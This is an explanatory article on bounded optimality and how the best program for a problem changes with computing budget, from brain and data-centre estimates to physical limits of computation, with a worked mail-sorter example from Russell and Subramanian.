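# How the best solution to a problem changes with the computing power available

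## What it means for a solution to be best on a given computer

The best way to solve a problem depends on the problem and on how much computation the solver can use. A *computing budget* is the operations, time and memory available to the solver. One can study its effect by holding the problem fixed and finding the best solution at each budget. With a larger budget, the solver should sometimes do more of the same thing, and sometimes use a different method or reach a different decision.

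Ways of playing chess can require vastly different amounts of computing power. In 1950 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described a procedure for perfect play that follows every legal line to the end of the game and chooses a move from the results. The tree of lines is finite, because the rules allow a draw once fifty moves pass without a capture or a pawn move. But it is far too big for any real computer, so the procedure is an *unbounded solution*, a complete specification that would work on an impossibly large machine. A human player looks at a handful of lines and judges from experience where they lead. A vast but finite machine between these extremes could search much further than a person, but not to the end of the game. Its best program might be Shannon's procedure with the search cut short, an enlarged version of the human method, or something unlike either. According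 to the Alignment Forum's article *unbounded analysis*, Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov 47 years after Shannon's paper, and the victory required several new ideas.

### Functions and programs

Comparing computing budgets exactly requires a definition of "best" that refers to the machine. Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) gives one, starting with a distinction between two things that are both commonly called a "strategy". An *agent function* is a mathematical rule that maps everything an agent has observed so far to an action. It could be a table with one row for every possible history, no matter how long the table is or how much computation it would take to fill in. An *agent program* is code that takes time to run on a particular machine M. At each time step, the machine executes a finite number of instructions, takes in the latest observation and outputs an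 action, which may be to do nothing while the program is still computing.

Every program running on M produces an agent function, which describes what the machine does after each history, including any delays. But not every agent function can be produced by a program on M. Russell and Subramanian call a function *feasible* for M if some program on M produces it. Feasible functions are a much smaller class than computable ones, because a program on this particular machine has to return the output at the right moment, not just eventually. In tournament chess, for example, exhaustive search would find the best move in any position, so the mapping from positions to best moves is computable. But a program running that search on a personal computer would run out of time before it finished, so the agent function it produced would be to make no move and lose on time.

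The designer ranks agents by what happens in the world. V(f, E) is the utility of the events that follow when function f controls the agent in environment E. If the designer is unsure which environment the agent will face, V is the average utility across the possible environments, weighted by their probability.

### Four standards of rationality

*Perfect rationality* means always taking the action with the highest expected utility, as if computation were free and instant. In symbols, the perfectly rational agent has the function

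f_opt = argmax_f V(f, E),

where "argmax" picks out whichever f makes V largest. The machine does not appear in the formula. The maximum runs over all agent functions, feasible or not, so f_opt is the same for a pocket calculator as for a supercomputer, and in any environment of interest there is usually no program on either that produces it.

*Calculative rationality* is a weaker standard, under which the agent must eventually return the action that was best when it began to deliberate, however late. *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning* (Hüllermeier, Mohr and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a requirement of computability with no limit on computing resources. Shannon's exhaustive search meets this standard, but meeting it doesn't guarantee a usable program. In Russell and Subramanian's illustration, a calculatively rational chess program may take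 10^50 times too long to choose its move.

An obvious repair is to count the thinking as part of the choice. In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good called this *type II rationality* and defined it as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs." Later writers call it *metalevel rationality*. In chess with a time limit per move, such an agent examines the sequence of positions that leads it to the best move, out of all the sequences it has time to examine. But finding that sequence also takes time, and it can be harder than the original problem. Approximations that take little computation, such as rules for when a chess program should stop looking ahead, help in practice, but nothing guarantees that they are the best available.

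*Bounded optimality* moves the choice from actions and deliberations to whole programs. Let L_M be the set of programs that machine M can run. The bounded-optimal program is

l_opt = argmax_{l ∈ L_M} V(l, M, E),

where V(l, M, E) is the value of the agent function that program l produces on M. Here the machine matters twice over, because it fixes which programs compete and how quickly each of them runs. Some program always meets the standard. A computer with 8 megabytes of program memory holds 2^26 bits, so it has at most 2^(2^26) possible programs, a number with about twenty million digits. Most of them do not play legal chess. But the list is finite, so at least one program on it has the best expected score under tournament conditions, and that program can actually run. (Russell and Subramanian remarked that they were not yet ready to announce which one it was.) On a machine so powerful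 that f_opt becomes feasible, the bounded-optimal program does exactly as well as a perfectly rational agent.

The idea that standards of rationality should fit the reasoner's capacities is older than these formulas. In 1955, the economist and political scientist Herbert Simon called for economics to replace its all-knowing "economic man" with behaviour that real organisms have the information and computing power to carry out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* traces the term "bounded rationality" to his 1957 work. Simon studied *satisficing*, in which an agent searches until it finds an option that meets a preset aspiration level. Theorists could calculate the best aspiration level for some problems, but Russell and Subramanian objected that this approach kept the agent's design fixed. In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster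 (2026) uses Simon's idea as a theoretical basis for today's AI agents.

### What can change as the budget grows

l_opt(B) denotes the best program on a machine with budget B. The question is how l_opt(B) changes as B grows while the environment and the utility function stay fixed.

Russell and Subramanian give a toy example of a machine with three decision procedures. One takes 2 seconds and scores 0.2 on average, another takes 5 seconds and scores 0.5, and the slowest takes 7 seconds and scores 0.7. If the deadline is known, the best program is the highest-scoring procedure that finishes in time. With a deadline of 4 seconds, only the 2-second procedure qualifies on the original machine. At 1.25 times the original speed, the 5-second procedure just fits. At 1.75 times, the 7-second procedure fits too, and beyond that l_opt(B) stops changing because no procedure scores higher. The best program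 can therefore stay the same over a range of budgets and then change abruptly.

More computing power can change the best solution in three ways. In a *change of quantity*, the method stays the same but a setting increases. For example, a program that estimates a lake's area by dropping random points on a map drops a million points instead of a thousand. In a *change of method*, a different procedure becomes best. With enough memory, for example, a program looks up the sine of an angle in a stored table instead of calculating it. In a *change of action*, the action the program chooses is different. For example, a delivery-planning program with one second of computing time sends the van by the motorway, but with an hour it finds that the back roads are quicker and chooses them.

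Quantity and method describe the program, while action describes the function that the program produces. A larger budget may therefore change the method without changing any action, or change an action just by raising a setting. The line between quantity and method is less sharp, because it depends on how one describes the program. Moving from one procedure to the next in the toy case is a change of quantity if the three are neural networks of increasing size, but a change of method if they are a rule of thumb, a statistical formula and a simulation. A workable test is whether raising a number in the existing code would be enough or a programmer would have to write a different procedure, though someone could get around this test by putting both procedures in one program and calling the switch between them a setting. Simon's satisficer could only ever show a change of quantity, because only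 its aspiration level is free to change.

A *crossover* is a budget, or a problem size, at which one method overtakes another. Suppose a quadratic method needs n² steps for a problem of size n, and a linear method needs 100n. With 2,500 steps, the quadratic method can handle problems up to size 50 and the linear method only up to size 25. With a million steps, the quadratic method can handle problems up to size 1,000 and the linear method up to size 10,000. The crossover is at 10,000 steps, where both methods can handle problems up to size 100.

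*From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) generalizes this, using the word *grasp* for the levels of performance a system can reach at each budget of work. If one system needs less work to reach a modest score and another needs less to reach a high score, neither is better at every budget. If we plot performance against budget for every possible program, the best attainable performance is the upper edge of all the curves, and l_opt(B) changes wherever that edge passes from one curve to another.

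### Why spare computation does not hurt a lone solver

Let V*(B) be the value that the best program achieves at budget B. For a solver acting alone, V*(B) never falls as B grows, because any program that runs on a smaller budget can also run on a larger one by waiting or leaving memory unused. Every agent function that was feasible therefore remains feasible, and new ones may become so, which means the maximum cannot fall. Sunehag builds the same property into the definition of grasp by counting a score as reachable within a budget if some run achieves it with *at most* that much work. In *Infinite Data/Compute Arguments in Alignment*, the blogger johnswentworth (2020) applies the reasoning to research problems, arguing that dropping a constraint cannot make a problem harder because any solution to the constrained version still solves the relaxed one.

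This result is modest, and it holds only if leaving computing power unused doesn't reduce utility. If the utility function includes the computer's weight or electricity bill, as it might for a spacecraft, a large machine doing nothing can be worse than a small one. The guarantee also covers only the best program, and a designer with more programs to choose from may pick a worse one. Because V is an expected value, a longer calculation can still give a worse answer on a particular occasion.

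The condition most likely to fail is that the solver is alone. Other players may respond to what a solver is *able* to compute, even if it leaves that capacity idle. Russell and Subramanian point to the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect. If the number of rounds is fixed and the players have unlimited computation, constant defection is the only equilibrium. If both players have small enough memories, an equilibrium close to full cooperation also exists, so giving both more memory can leave both worse off.

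### One instance or a growing family

One way to hold the problem fixed is to fix a single instance, such as one chess position. The best program at almost any computing budget B is then a tiny one that prints the right move and stops. This program exists even if nobody knows which move is right. Bounded optimality counts the resources needed to run a program but not those needed to find it, so the definition makes the problem trivial for a single instance.

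The same thing happens less completely with *precomputation*, which is work done in advance and stored so that less remains when the decision comes. Building a table of solved chess endgames takes an enormous amount of calculation, but looking up a position in it takes almost none. Sunehag therefore treats obtaining a capability as a separate task that requires its own resources, and any claim about the best solution at a given budget has to state whether the budget includes the preparation.

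A comparison between computing budgets also has to keep hints constant, or it will attribute the effect of the hints to computing power. In one of Sunehag's examples, a program searches for a secret string of n bits by testing candidates in order until a checker accepts one. If the secret comes last, the search takes 2^n tests, and each leading bit that someone reveals beforehand halves that number. For a 20-bit secret, that is about a million tests without hints and 1,024 if the first ten bits are known.

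Computer scientists usually avoid the trivial case by defining a problem as an infinite family of ever larger instances, such as numbers with more and more digits or tours through more and more cities. No finite table can hold all the answers, so the program has to compute them. In classical complexity theory, an algorithm is optimal if, on all inputs above some size, its worst-case running time is at most a constant multiple of any other algorithm's. Neither the size nor the constant has to be small, so an optimal algorithm can still be a poor choice for every input that a real machine will ever receive. Chess on the ordinary board is a single finite game, so growth rates don't apply to it, and the best solution depends on the absolute size of the computing budget.

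Russell and Subramanian applied the same tolerance for constant factors to agents, in a weaker standard called asymptotic bounded optimality. They speculated that designs meeting this standard would stay stable across fairly wide variations in speed and memory, except on computers so small that a slight improvement alters the best program, or so powerful that perfectly rational decisions become feasible. They gave no figures for how small or how powerful a computer must be for these exceptions to apply.

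## How much computation brains, data centres, molecular machines and physical law allow

Computing budgets range from about 10^15 operations per second for a human brain to about 10^102 for all the matter in the observable universe. Brains and data centres exist, but the larger figures come from designs nobody has built and from limits set by physical law. The figures are also in different units. Data-centre ratings are in arithmetic operations on 8-bit numbers, figures for processor designs are in instructions, and physical limits are in single bit flips. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes several hundred logic-gate operations, so a comparison between these units can be wrong by a factor of a thousand or so.

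### Brains and data centres

Neurons do not execute instructions, so a brain's speed cannot be counted in instructions per second. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) estimates how fast a computer would have to be to perform tasks as well as a brain, given the right software. It measures speed in FLOPs per second, where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on two numbers stored as digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation. The most direct estimate counts the signals, called spikes, that pass through the brain's synapses. There are between 10^13 and 10^15 of these each second, and if a computer uses 1 to 100 FLOPs for each one, it needs 10^13 to 10^17 FLOPs per second.

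Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 floating-point operations per second are enough to match the human brain's performance on tasks, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 are required. These are one philosopher's judgements, made after consulting more than 30 experts, and Carlsmith warned that the choice of experts may have favoured low figures. A program that works quite differently from a brain might need far less computation. The estimates are for the brain's machinery, and a person calculating deliberately is far slower, managing roughly one step per second when adding a column of figures on paper.

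The largest AI data centre of late 2026 is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware. Its computing equipment draws up to 1,246 megawatts and has the computing power of 1.475 million NVIDIA H100 chips. Epoch AI rates one H100 at 1.979 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second, which puts the site's peak at 2.9 × 10^21. That equals about three million brains at Carlsmith's 10^15 operations per second per brain, or 29,000 at 10^17. Epoch AI expects its capacity estimates for record-holding sites to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true value 80% of the time.

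A budget can also be a total instead of a rate. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for the language model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOPs. Colossus 2 could do that in two days at its peak rate, though real training takes longer because chips sometimes wait for data and some of the work needs more precise arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that training computation for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If that trend has held, the largest runs of 2026 have passed 10^27 FLOPs, but developers seldom publish the figure. Estimates of training computation are much rougher than estimates for data centres. Epoch AI labels its own as accurate to within a factor of 3, 10 or 30, depending on the evidence.

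### The energy cost of erasing a bit

At full load, Colossus 2 spends about 4 × 10^-13 joules on each 8-bit operation. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, found a lower bound on the energy of one kind of step, erasing a bit. The laws that govern atoms are one-to-one, which means that a complete description of the present fixes the past. Erasure turns both a 0 and a 1 into a 0, so the computer's memory no longer shows which it was. That information has to go somewhere, and in practice it goes into the random motion of the surrounding molecules. Their entropy rises by at least k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. At temperature T, this means giving off heat of at least

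E = kT ln 2.

At a room temperature of 300 kelvin, E is 1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. One watt can therefore power about 3.5 × 10^20 erasures a second. American Scientist's *Computers That Can Run Backwards* (2017) calculates that a computer with 10^12 transistors, each switching 10^12 times a second, must give off about 3 kilowatts of heat if every switch erases a bit. Two groups confirmed Landauer's bound experimentally in 2012.

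Today's chips use far more energy than the physical minimum needed to erase a bit. The energy Colossus 2 uses for one 8-bit operation would be enough to erase about 150 million bits at that minimum, while the operation involves only several hundred gates. Engineers could cut the energy per operation by a factor of a hundred thousand before the minimum became the obstacle.

The bound also gives a rough upper limit on the computing power needed to match the brain. A brain runs on about 20 watts, which at body temperature is enough energy for at most about 7 × 10^21 bit erasures a second. If each FLOP the computer needs corresponds to at least one erasure in the brain, then 7 × 10^21 FLOP per second should suffice. Carlsmith considered it unlikely that the true requirement exceeds such a limit, but did not find the argument conclusive.

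### Computing without erasing

Landauer's bound applies only to steps that lose information. The operation NOT loses none, because the input can be worked out from the output. AND loses information, because its output is 0 for three of the four possible input pairs. The Toffoli gate can compute AND without this loss. It takes three bits, leaves the first two unchanged, and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the first two, which still hold the original inputs. Other starting values give NOT and copying, so circuits of Toffoli gates can run any program.

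A machine that never erases anything builds up a record of every step, and Landauer concluded that this record would soon fill the memory. In 1973 his colleague Charles Bennett found a solution. The machine runs the program forward, copies the answer, and then runs the program backward, which returns the working memory to its starting state without erasing it. This takes about twice as long as an ordinary computation, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?*

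It also needs enough memory to hold the whole record until the backward run begins. In 1989, Bennett reduced the memory needed by saving checkpoints. For a program with 1,024 stages, the simple method keeps records of all 1,024 and runs 2,048 stages, counting both directions. The checkpoint method runs to the halfway point, saves the state there, continues to the end and then undoes the first half. It handles each half the same way. It never holds more than 11 saved states besides the input, but it runs 3^10 = 59,049 stages, about 58 times the original work. Dividing the program into more than two parts at each level reduces the running time but uses more memory.

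Reversible machines also have to run slowly to give off little heat. Voltage changes heat a wire, and faster changes heat it more. In 2022 Hannah Earley, then at the University of Cambridge, calculated how a reversible computer's heat depends on its speed, and found that the heat reaches zero only if the machine runs infinitely slowly. This favours many slow chips over a few fast ones. If heat per operation is proportional to speed, four chips at quarter speed do the work of one at full speed and give off a quarter of the heat. Correcting random errors also produces heat, because the machine has to erase the unwanted information, and Landauer's bound sets a minimum on the heat this releases.

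Engineers at MIT built prototype reversible chips in the 1990s, but ordinary chips were then improving so quickly that industry saw no need for them. Quanta Magazine reported in May 2025 that Earley's company, Vaire Computing, was developing a commercial version. The large AI data centres of 2026 run on conventional chips from NVIDIA, Google and Amazon.

### Computers with molecular parts

Eric Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992) describes a mechanical computer with parts a few atoms across. Rods with small knobs slide past one another inside a solid block. Each rod's position stores a bit, and the computer performs logic through the knobs, which can block the movement of crossing rods. Drexler calculates that a processor with about a million of these interlocks would fit in a cube 400 nanometres wide and execute 10^9 instructions per second on 60 billionths of a watt, or roughly 10^16 instructions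 per joule. A trillion such processors would execute 10^21 instructions per second and draw up to 100 kilowatts. A 1-kilowatt machine, which could run from a household socket, would execute 10^19 instructions per second.

If all million interlocks erased a bit at every instruction, then by Landauer's bound the erasures alone would use about fifty times as much energy as Drexler estimates for the whole processor. The design therefore depends on mostly reversible logic.

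Ralph Merkle and colleagues proposed a simpler mechanism, with no sliding parts, in *Mechanical Computing Systems Using Only Links and Rotary Joints* (2018). Stiff links turn on joints, and the basic element is a lock, a pair of links arranged so that once either has moved, the other cannot. Their simulations suggest that a molecular version would use far less energy than electronics, but they had not built a working system at any scale.

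Chemists and physicists have disputed whether anyone could build such machines. The chemist Richard Smalley argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that a molecular assembler would need too many "fingers" to fit around a reaction site, and that atoms would stick to the fingers instead of going where they should. Drexler answered that his proposal needs no such fingers because it holds reactive molecules in position and lets them react by ordinary chemistry, much as enzymes do. Smalley replied that enzymes work in water, where nobody can make the hard crystalline materials the designs need. The physicist Richard Jones argued in *Soft Machines* (2004) that at this scale heat constantly shakes every part and surfaces attract one another strongly, which could jam the machinery or cause far more friction than Drexler allowed for.

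Smalley's objection about fingers is weak against what Drexler actually proposed. Jones's points bear directly on the speed and energy figures, and only experiments can settle them, but few have been done. In 2003 Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues used a microscope tip to pull single silicon atoms off a surface and put them back by mechanical contact alone, but a trillion processors with a million interlocks each would have 10^18 moving parts. A committee of the US National Research Council concluded in 2006 that nobody could yet reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency of this kind of manufacturing.

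The dispute matters less than one might expect for the size of the budget. Colossus 2 already performs about as many operations per second as Drexler's 100-kilowatt machine, if an 8-bit operation counts the same as an instruction, but it needs more than ten thousand times the power. The dispute matters much more for planet-sized machines, where heat is the main constraint.

### Planets and stars

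Filling the Earth's volume with Drexler's processors would in theory give more than 10^49 instructions per second, but the heat would vaporise the planet. Heat can leave only through the surface, which at 300 kelvin radiates about 460 watts per square metre, or about 2 × 10^17 watts for an Earth-sized machine. At 10^16 instructions per joule, that supports about 2 × 10^33 instructions per second. Anders Sandberg's *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (1999) examines how heat and signal delay would shape computers on this scale.

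Going further requires spreading the matter out. Robert Bradbury proposed a "Matrioshka brain", a set of nested shells of computers around a star, in which each shell runs on the waste heat of the one inside it. Nick Bostrom's *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003) cites Bradbury's rough estimate of 10^42 operations per second for a computer with about the mass of a large planet. The Sun's output of 3.8 × 10^26 watts would support a similar figure, about 4 × 10^42 instructions per second at Drexler's efficiency.

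### The limits for a kilogram and for the universe

Some limits hold for any technology. The physicist Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, started from a theorem of quantum mechanics: a system with average energy E needs a time of at least πħ/2E to change into a clearly different state, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant. A computer with energy E can therefore perform at most

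2E/πħ

operations per second. The whole energy of one kilogram of matter, from E = mc², is 9 × 10^16 joules, which allows 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. Adding more logic gates does not raise the total, because each gate then has a smaller share of the energy and runs more slowly. Entropy limits the memory. A kilogram in a volume of one litre can hold about 2 × 10^31 bits.

Reaching this limit would mean converting the entire computer into radiation at about 600 million degrees, and Lloyd compared the memory's typical state to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if only one operation in 10^10 went wrong, removing the errors would take 4 × 10^26 watts, about the output of the Sun. For a computer still made of atoms, Lloyd estimated 10^40 operations per second, from 10^25 nuclei that each store a bit and change it up to 10^15 times a second. Nearly all of those operations would have to be reversible,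 because if each erased a bit at room temperature, the one-kilogram computer would give off more than a hundred times the power of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd applied the same theorem to the part of the universe from which light has had time to reach us. He multiplied its volume by the density of matter, converted the result to energy, and found that it can have performed at most about 10^120 operations on 10^90 bits since the universe began. Dividing by the universe's age gives roughly 10^102 operations per second.

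| Budget | Operations per second | Operations per year | Source and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 10^15 | 3 × 10^22 | Carlsmith; plausible range 10^13 to 10^17 per second |
| Largest known training run | – | 5 × 10^26 in total | Epoch AI; error of at least a factor of 3 possible |
| Molecular computer, 1 kilowatt | 10^19 | 3 × 10^26 | Drexler; nobody has built one |
| Molecular computer, 100 kilowatts | 10^21 | 3 × 10^28 | Drexler; nobody has built one |
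| Largest AI data centre, late 2026 | 2.9 × 10^21 | 9 × 10^28 | Epoch AI; peak rate, probably within a factor of 1.3 |
| Earth-sized molecular computer | 2 × 10^33 | 7 × 10^40 | Drexler's efficiency and the heat an Earth-sized surface can radiate; speculative |
| One kilogram of ordinary matter | 10^40 | 3 × 10^47 | Lloyd; upper limit, order of magnitude |
| Star-powered computer | 10^42 | 3 × 10^49 | Bradbury, cited by Bostrom; speculative |
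| One kilogram, all energy in use | 5.4 × 10^50 | 1.7 × 10^58 | Lloyd; upper limit, probably out of reach |
| Observable universe | 10^102 | 3 × 10^109 | Lloyd; upper limit, order of magnitude |
| No limit | unlimited | unlimited | mathematical idealisation |

These differences matter less the faster the work grows with the size of the problem. In a search for a secret string, every extra bit doubles the number of candidates. At one test per operation, Colossus 2 could try every 96-bit string in a year, and a star-powered computer could try every 164-bit string. The whole universe, working since the Big Bang, could have tried every 398-bit string. A thousandfold error in any row changes the string length by only ten bits, so even the speculative rows are accurate enough for problems like this. When the work is proportional to the problem's size, the same error changes the largest size that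 can be handled by a factor of a thousand.

### Memory, signal delay and work that must happen in order

Two computers with the same number of operations per second can have very different abilities, partly because their memory can differ. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a brain simulation whose connection strengths would have filled 10,000 terabytes. He did not have that much storage, so the program regenerated the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step, as Carlsmith relates. Extra computation replaced memory in that case, but the exchange has limits in both directions. A table with one entry for every possible 300-bit input would have 2 × 10^90 entries, more than the number of bits that all the matter in the universe can store.

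Data also has to reach where the machine will use it. Reading 10^23 bits one after another, at 10^12 bits per second, takes about three thousand years. Moving data is already a practical problem. In November 2026, Epoch AI published an index that compares AI chips by their memory and by communication between chips, as well as by operations per second.

No signal travels faster than light. Light takes 0.04 seconds to cross the Earth's diameter, and in that time one of Drexler's processors completes about 40 million instructions. Crossing a shell as wide as the Earth's orbit takes almost 17 minutes, or a trillion instructions. Machines this large behave more like a vast number of small computers exchanging messages after long delays than like one fast computer. Even in Lloyd's one-litre computer, a typical bit flips about 10^10 times while a signal crosses from one side to the other. Compressing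 the computer shortens the delay but reduces its memory. A kilogram squeezed into a black hole would have the same limit on operations per second as Lloyd's one-litre computer, but would hold only 4 × 10^16 bits.

Delay would matter little if every task split into independent pieces, but many tasks have steps that need the result of the step before. The computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out the consequence in 1967. If a fraction s of the work must happen in sequence and the rest divides evenly among N processors, the speedup over a single processor is

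1 / (s + (1 − s)/N).

If s is 1%, the speedup cannot exceed 100, however large N is. On Drexler's 100-kilowatt machine, which has a trillion processors, such a program would run at 10^11 instructions per second, a ten-billionth of the machine's capacity. A fully sequential program would run at 10^9 instructions per second, slower than on an ordinary laptop.

Chip makers stopped raising clock speeds at around 3 gigahertz in about 2005 because faster chips burned out, according to American Scientist. Since then, computing power has grown mostly by running more operations in parallel. Between August 2024 and late 2026, the capacity of the largest AI data centre grew about eighteenfold, from 80,000 H100-equivalents to 1.475 million, but the speed at which one step can follow another hardly changed. Reversible computing would increase parallelism further, since it saves energy by running more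 chips more slowly.

Physical limits also leave far more room to increase total computation than to speed up sequential steps. Lloyd's figure for ordinary matter is 10^15 changes per bit per second, only about 300,000 times the rate of a 3-gigahertz clock, but the total for one kilogram is more than 10^18 times the capacity of Colossus 2. A calculation that applies a scrambling function to its own output 10^20 times, with no known shortcut, would take a 3-gigahertz processor about a thousand years at one application per clock cycle. A planet full of such processors would take just as long, because each application needs the result of the one before.

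## Sorting mail before the next letter arrives

For most real problems, nobody can say which program is best on a given computer. Russell and Subramanian therefore chose a problem simple enough to allow a proof, an automatic mail sorter. A feeder brings the sorter one letter at a time. The sorter scans the ZIP code (the American postcode) and sends the letter to the bin for that destination or to a reject bin. If the next letter arrives before the current one has gone to a bin, the machine jams.

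The sorter has several recognition procedures, such as neural networks of different sizes. Each has a running time and a quality, which is the average score from acting on its answer. If a correct delivery scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, a procedure's quality is the probability that it reads the ZIP code correctly. A program is a list of procedures to run in order on the same image. When time runs out or the list ends, the sorter acts on the answer of the highest-quality procedure that has finished.

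So "best" here means best among such lists. The proofs do not cover programs in which one network passes partial results to the next, which Russell and Subramanian left for later work.

### A known deadline

When the deadline is known, the best program runs only the best procedure that can finish in time, as in the earlier toy example. Running anything else first would use up time without improving the final answer.

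If the deadline in that example is 6 seconds, the 2-second procedure (quality 0.2) needs a machine running at 1/3 of its normal speed or faster, the 5-second procedure (0.5) needs at least 5/6, and the 7-second procedure (0.7) needs at least 7/6. Below 1/3 of normal speed, the sorter can only reject letters. At normal speed it scores 0.5. It still scores 0.5 if the machine is 16% faster, but scores 0.7 if the machine is 17% faster.

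### A price on every second

Some tasks have no deadline, but every second of computation lowers the net score, as when a taxi is waiting. If the penalty is c per second, a procedure with quality q and running time t has a net score of q − ct. The best program is again a single procedure, the one with the highest net score, because the sorter uses only one answer and every extra procedure adds to the penalty.

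The three procedures all gain 0.1 of quality per second of running time, so a procedure that runs for t seconds has a net score of t(0.1 − c), where c is the penalty per second. When c is 0.09, the 7-second procedure scores 0.07, and the others score 0.05 and 0.02. When c is 0.11, all three scores are negative, with the slowest procedure scoring lowest, so the sorter should run none of them. The best choice changes from the slowest procedure to no procedure as c passes 0.1, and the 5-second procedure is never the single best choice.

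A faster machine has the same effect as a smaller penalty for each second used. If the penalty is 0.2 per second, the sorter should run nothing on a machine below twice the normal speed and the 7-second procedure on a machine above it.

The jump occurs because quality rises in a straight line with running time. Usually, each additional second improves quality by less than the one before. For example, suppose the sorter can have a network of any size, and a network that runs for t seconds has accuracy 1 − e^(−0.9t), the curve Russell and Subramanian used in their simulations. If each second of running time subtracts 0.1 from the value of the result, the best network runs for 2.4 seconds. On a machine ten times as fast, the best network does about twice as much computation but finishes in half a second. Most of the extra speed is used to act sooner, and only a little to improve the answer.

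### A deadline that could come at any moment

Letters arrive at irregular intervals, so a real sorter's deadline is unknown in advance. In Russell and Subramanian's model, the sorter gets a signal when the next letter arrives and can immediately act on the best answer it has. When the deadline is unknown, it can make sense to run several procedures, so that a fast one provides a fallback if a slower one doesn't finish. The model leaves out the harder case with no signal, such as a researcher who keeps improving a paper and may find that a rival has published first.

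Suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds. The 5-second procedure finishes in time on half of all letters, so on its own it scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the sorter runs the 2-second procedure first, it has an answer of quality 0.2 after 2 seconds and one of quality 0.5 after 7 seconds. This sequence also scores 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. Russell and Subramanian correctly give the sequence as optimal, but by their formula the 5-second procedure alone is equally good. Having an early answer raises the score by exactly as much as delaying the better answer lowers it, because quality is proportional to running time. If the 2-second procedure had a quality of 0.3 instead, the sequence would score 0.30 and no single procedure would score more than 0.25.

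With that better fast procedure, the best program changes with the machine's speed as follows:

| Speed, relative to normal | Best program |
|---|---|
| below 0.2 | reject every letter |
| 0.2 to 0.7 | the 2-second procedure |
| 0.7 to 1.1 | the 2-second procedure, then the 5-second procedure |
| above 1.1 | the 2-second procedure, then the 7-second procedure |

The fast procedure remains part of the best solution at every speed above 0.2, but it helps less as speed increases. It adds 0.035 to what the 7-second procedure would score alone at twice normal speed, and only 0.007 at ten times normal speed.

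Finding the best sequence among many procedures takes more work. A procedure is useless if it runs after one of higher quality, since the sorter would ignore its answer, so only lists in order of increasing quality need checking. With 40 procedures that still leaves 2^40 lists, about a trillion. Russell and Subramanian avoid checking them all by using dynamic programming, which builds long solutions out of stored shorter ones. Let S(i, t) be the value of the best list that ends with procedure i finishing at time t, and let P(t) be the probability that the deadline has come by then. If t_i is the running time of procedure i and q_i its quality,

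S(i, t) = max_k [S(k, t − t_i) + (q_i − q_k)(1 − P(t))],

where k runs over the procedures of lower quality, and over the option of having run nothing, which has quality 0. Adding procedure i raises the quality of the answer from q_k to q_i, but only on letters whose deadline falls after t. In the example with the improved fast procedure, that procedure alone is worth 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. Adding the 5-second procedure contributes (0.5 − 0.3) × 0.3 = 0.06, for a total of 0.30.

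The number of steps is proportional to n²L, where n is the number of procedures and L is the sum of their running times. For 40 networks that take from 1 to 40 seconds, this is about 1.3 million. But L is measured in time units, so it grows tenfold with every extra digit of precision in the timings. Rounding the timings gives a good approximation quickly. An exact method that is fast for every deadline distribution may not exist. John Binder showed in 1994 that an algorithm that can learn the distribution only by evaluating P(t) at individual times needs exponentially many evaluations in the worst case.

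The best program therefore depends on the kind of time pressure as well as the amount. A designer who knows only that the sorter has an average of 5 seconds per letter cannot yet tell whether it should run one network or several.

### Forty simulated networks

Russell and Subramanian tested how much the sequence gains over a single network, the design used in a real sorting chip that Bernhard Boser and colleagues described in 1992. They simulated 40 networks with running times from 1 to 40 seconds and accuracy given by the curve above. Letters arrived at random times, at a chosen average rate. The best sequence and the best single network both achieved the most per second at about six letters a minute, and at that rate the sequence did about 7% better on the same hardware.

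They also tried two rules of thumb. One was to use the network whose running time equals the average gap between letters. It matched the best single network when the gaps averaged 2 seconds or less, but did far worse above 5 seconds. The other was to use a network that finishes before the next letter arrives 90% of the time. This did badly at average gaps of up to 3 seconds but matched the best single network above 4 seconds.

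The score per letter depends only on the ratio of running time to the gap between letters, so longer gaps have the same effect as a faster machine. With average gaps of 1 to 4 seconds, equivalent to a slow machine, a few short networks did better than one longer network. With gaps of 7 seconds or more, the sequence gained because its short network usually finished in time, so the sorter rejected fewer letters.

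Another test kept the average gap between letters at 20 seconds and varied the spread of the gaps. The sequence scored about the same at every spread, and its lead over the best single network grew as the spread widened. This fits the theorem for known deadlines, under which a sequence has no advantage if every gap is exactly 20 seconds.

The 7% figure is not an estimate for real sorters, because the accuracies behind it came from a formula. Under that formula, all 35 of the 40 networks that run for 6 seconds or more are over 99.5% accurate, so most of the choices hardly differed in quality.

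### One program for every deadline

All these programs are tailored to a particular machine and a particular kind of deadline. Asymptotic bounded optimality, the looser standard mentioned earlier, has an exact definition. A program l meets it on machine M if there are a constant k and a size n₀ such that, for every rival program l′ and every n > n₀,

V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n).

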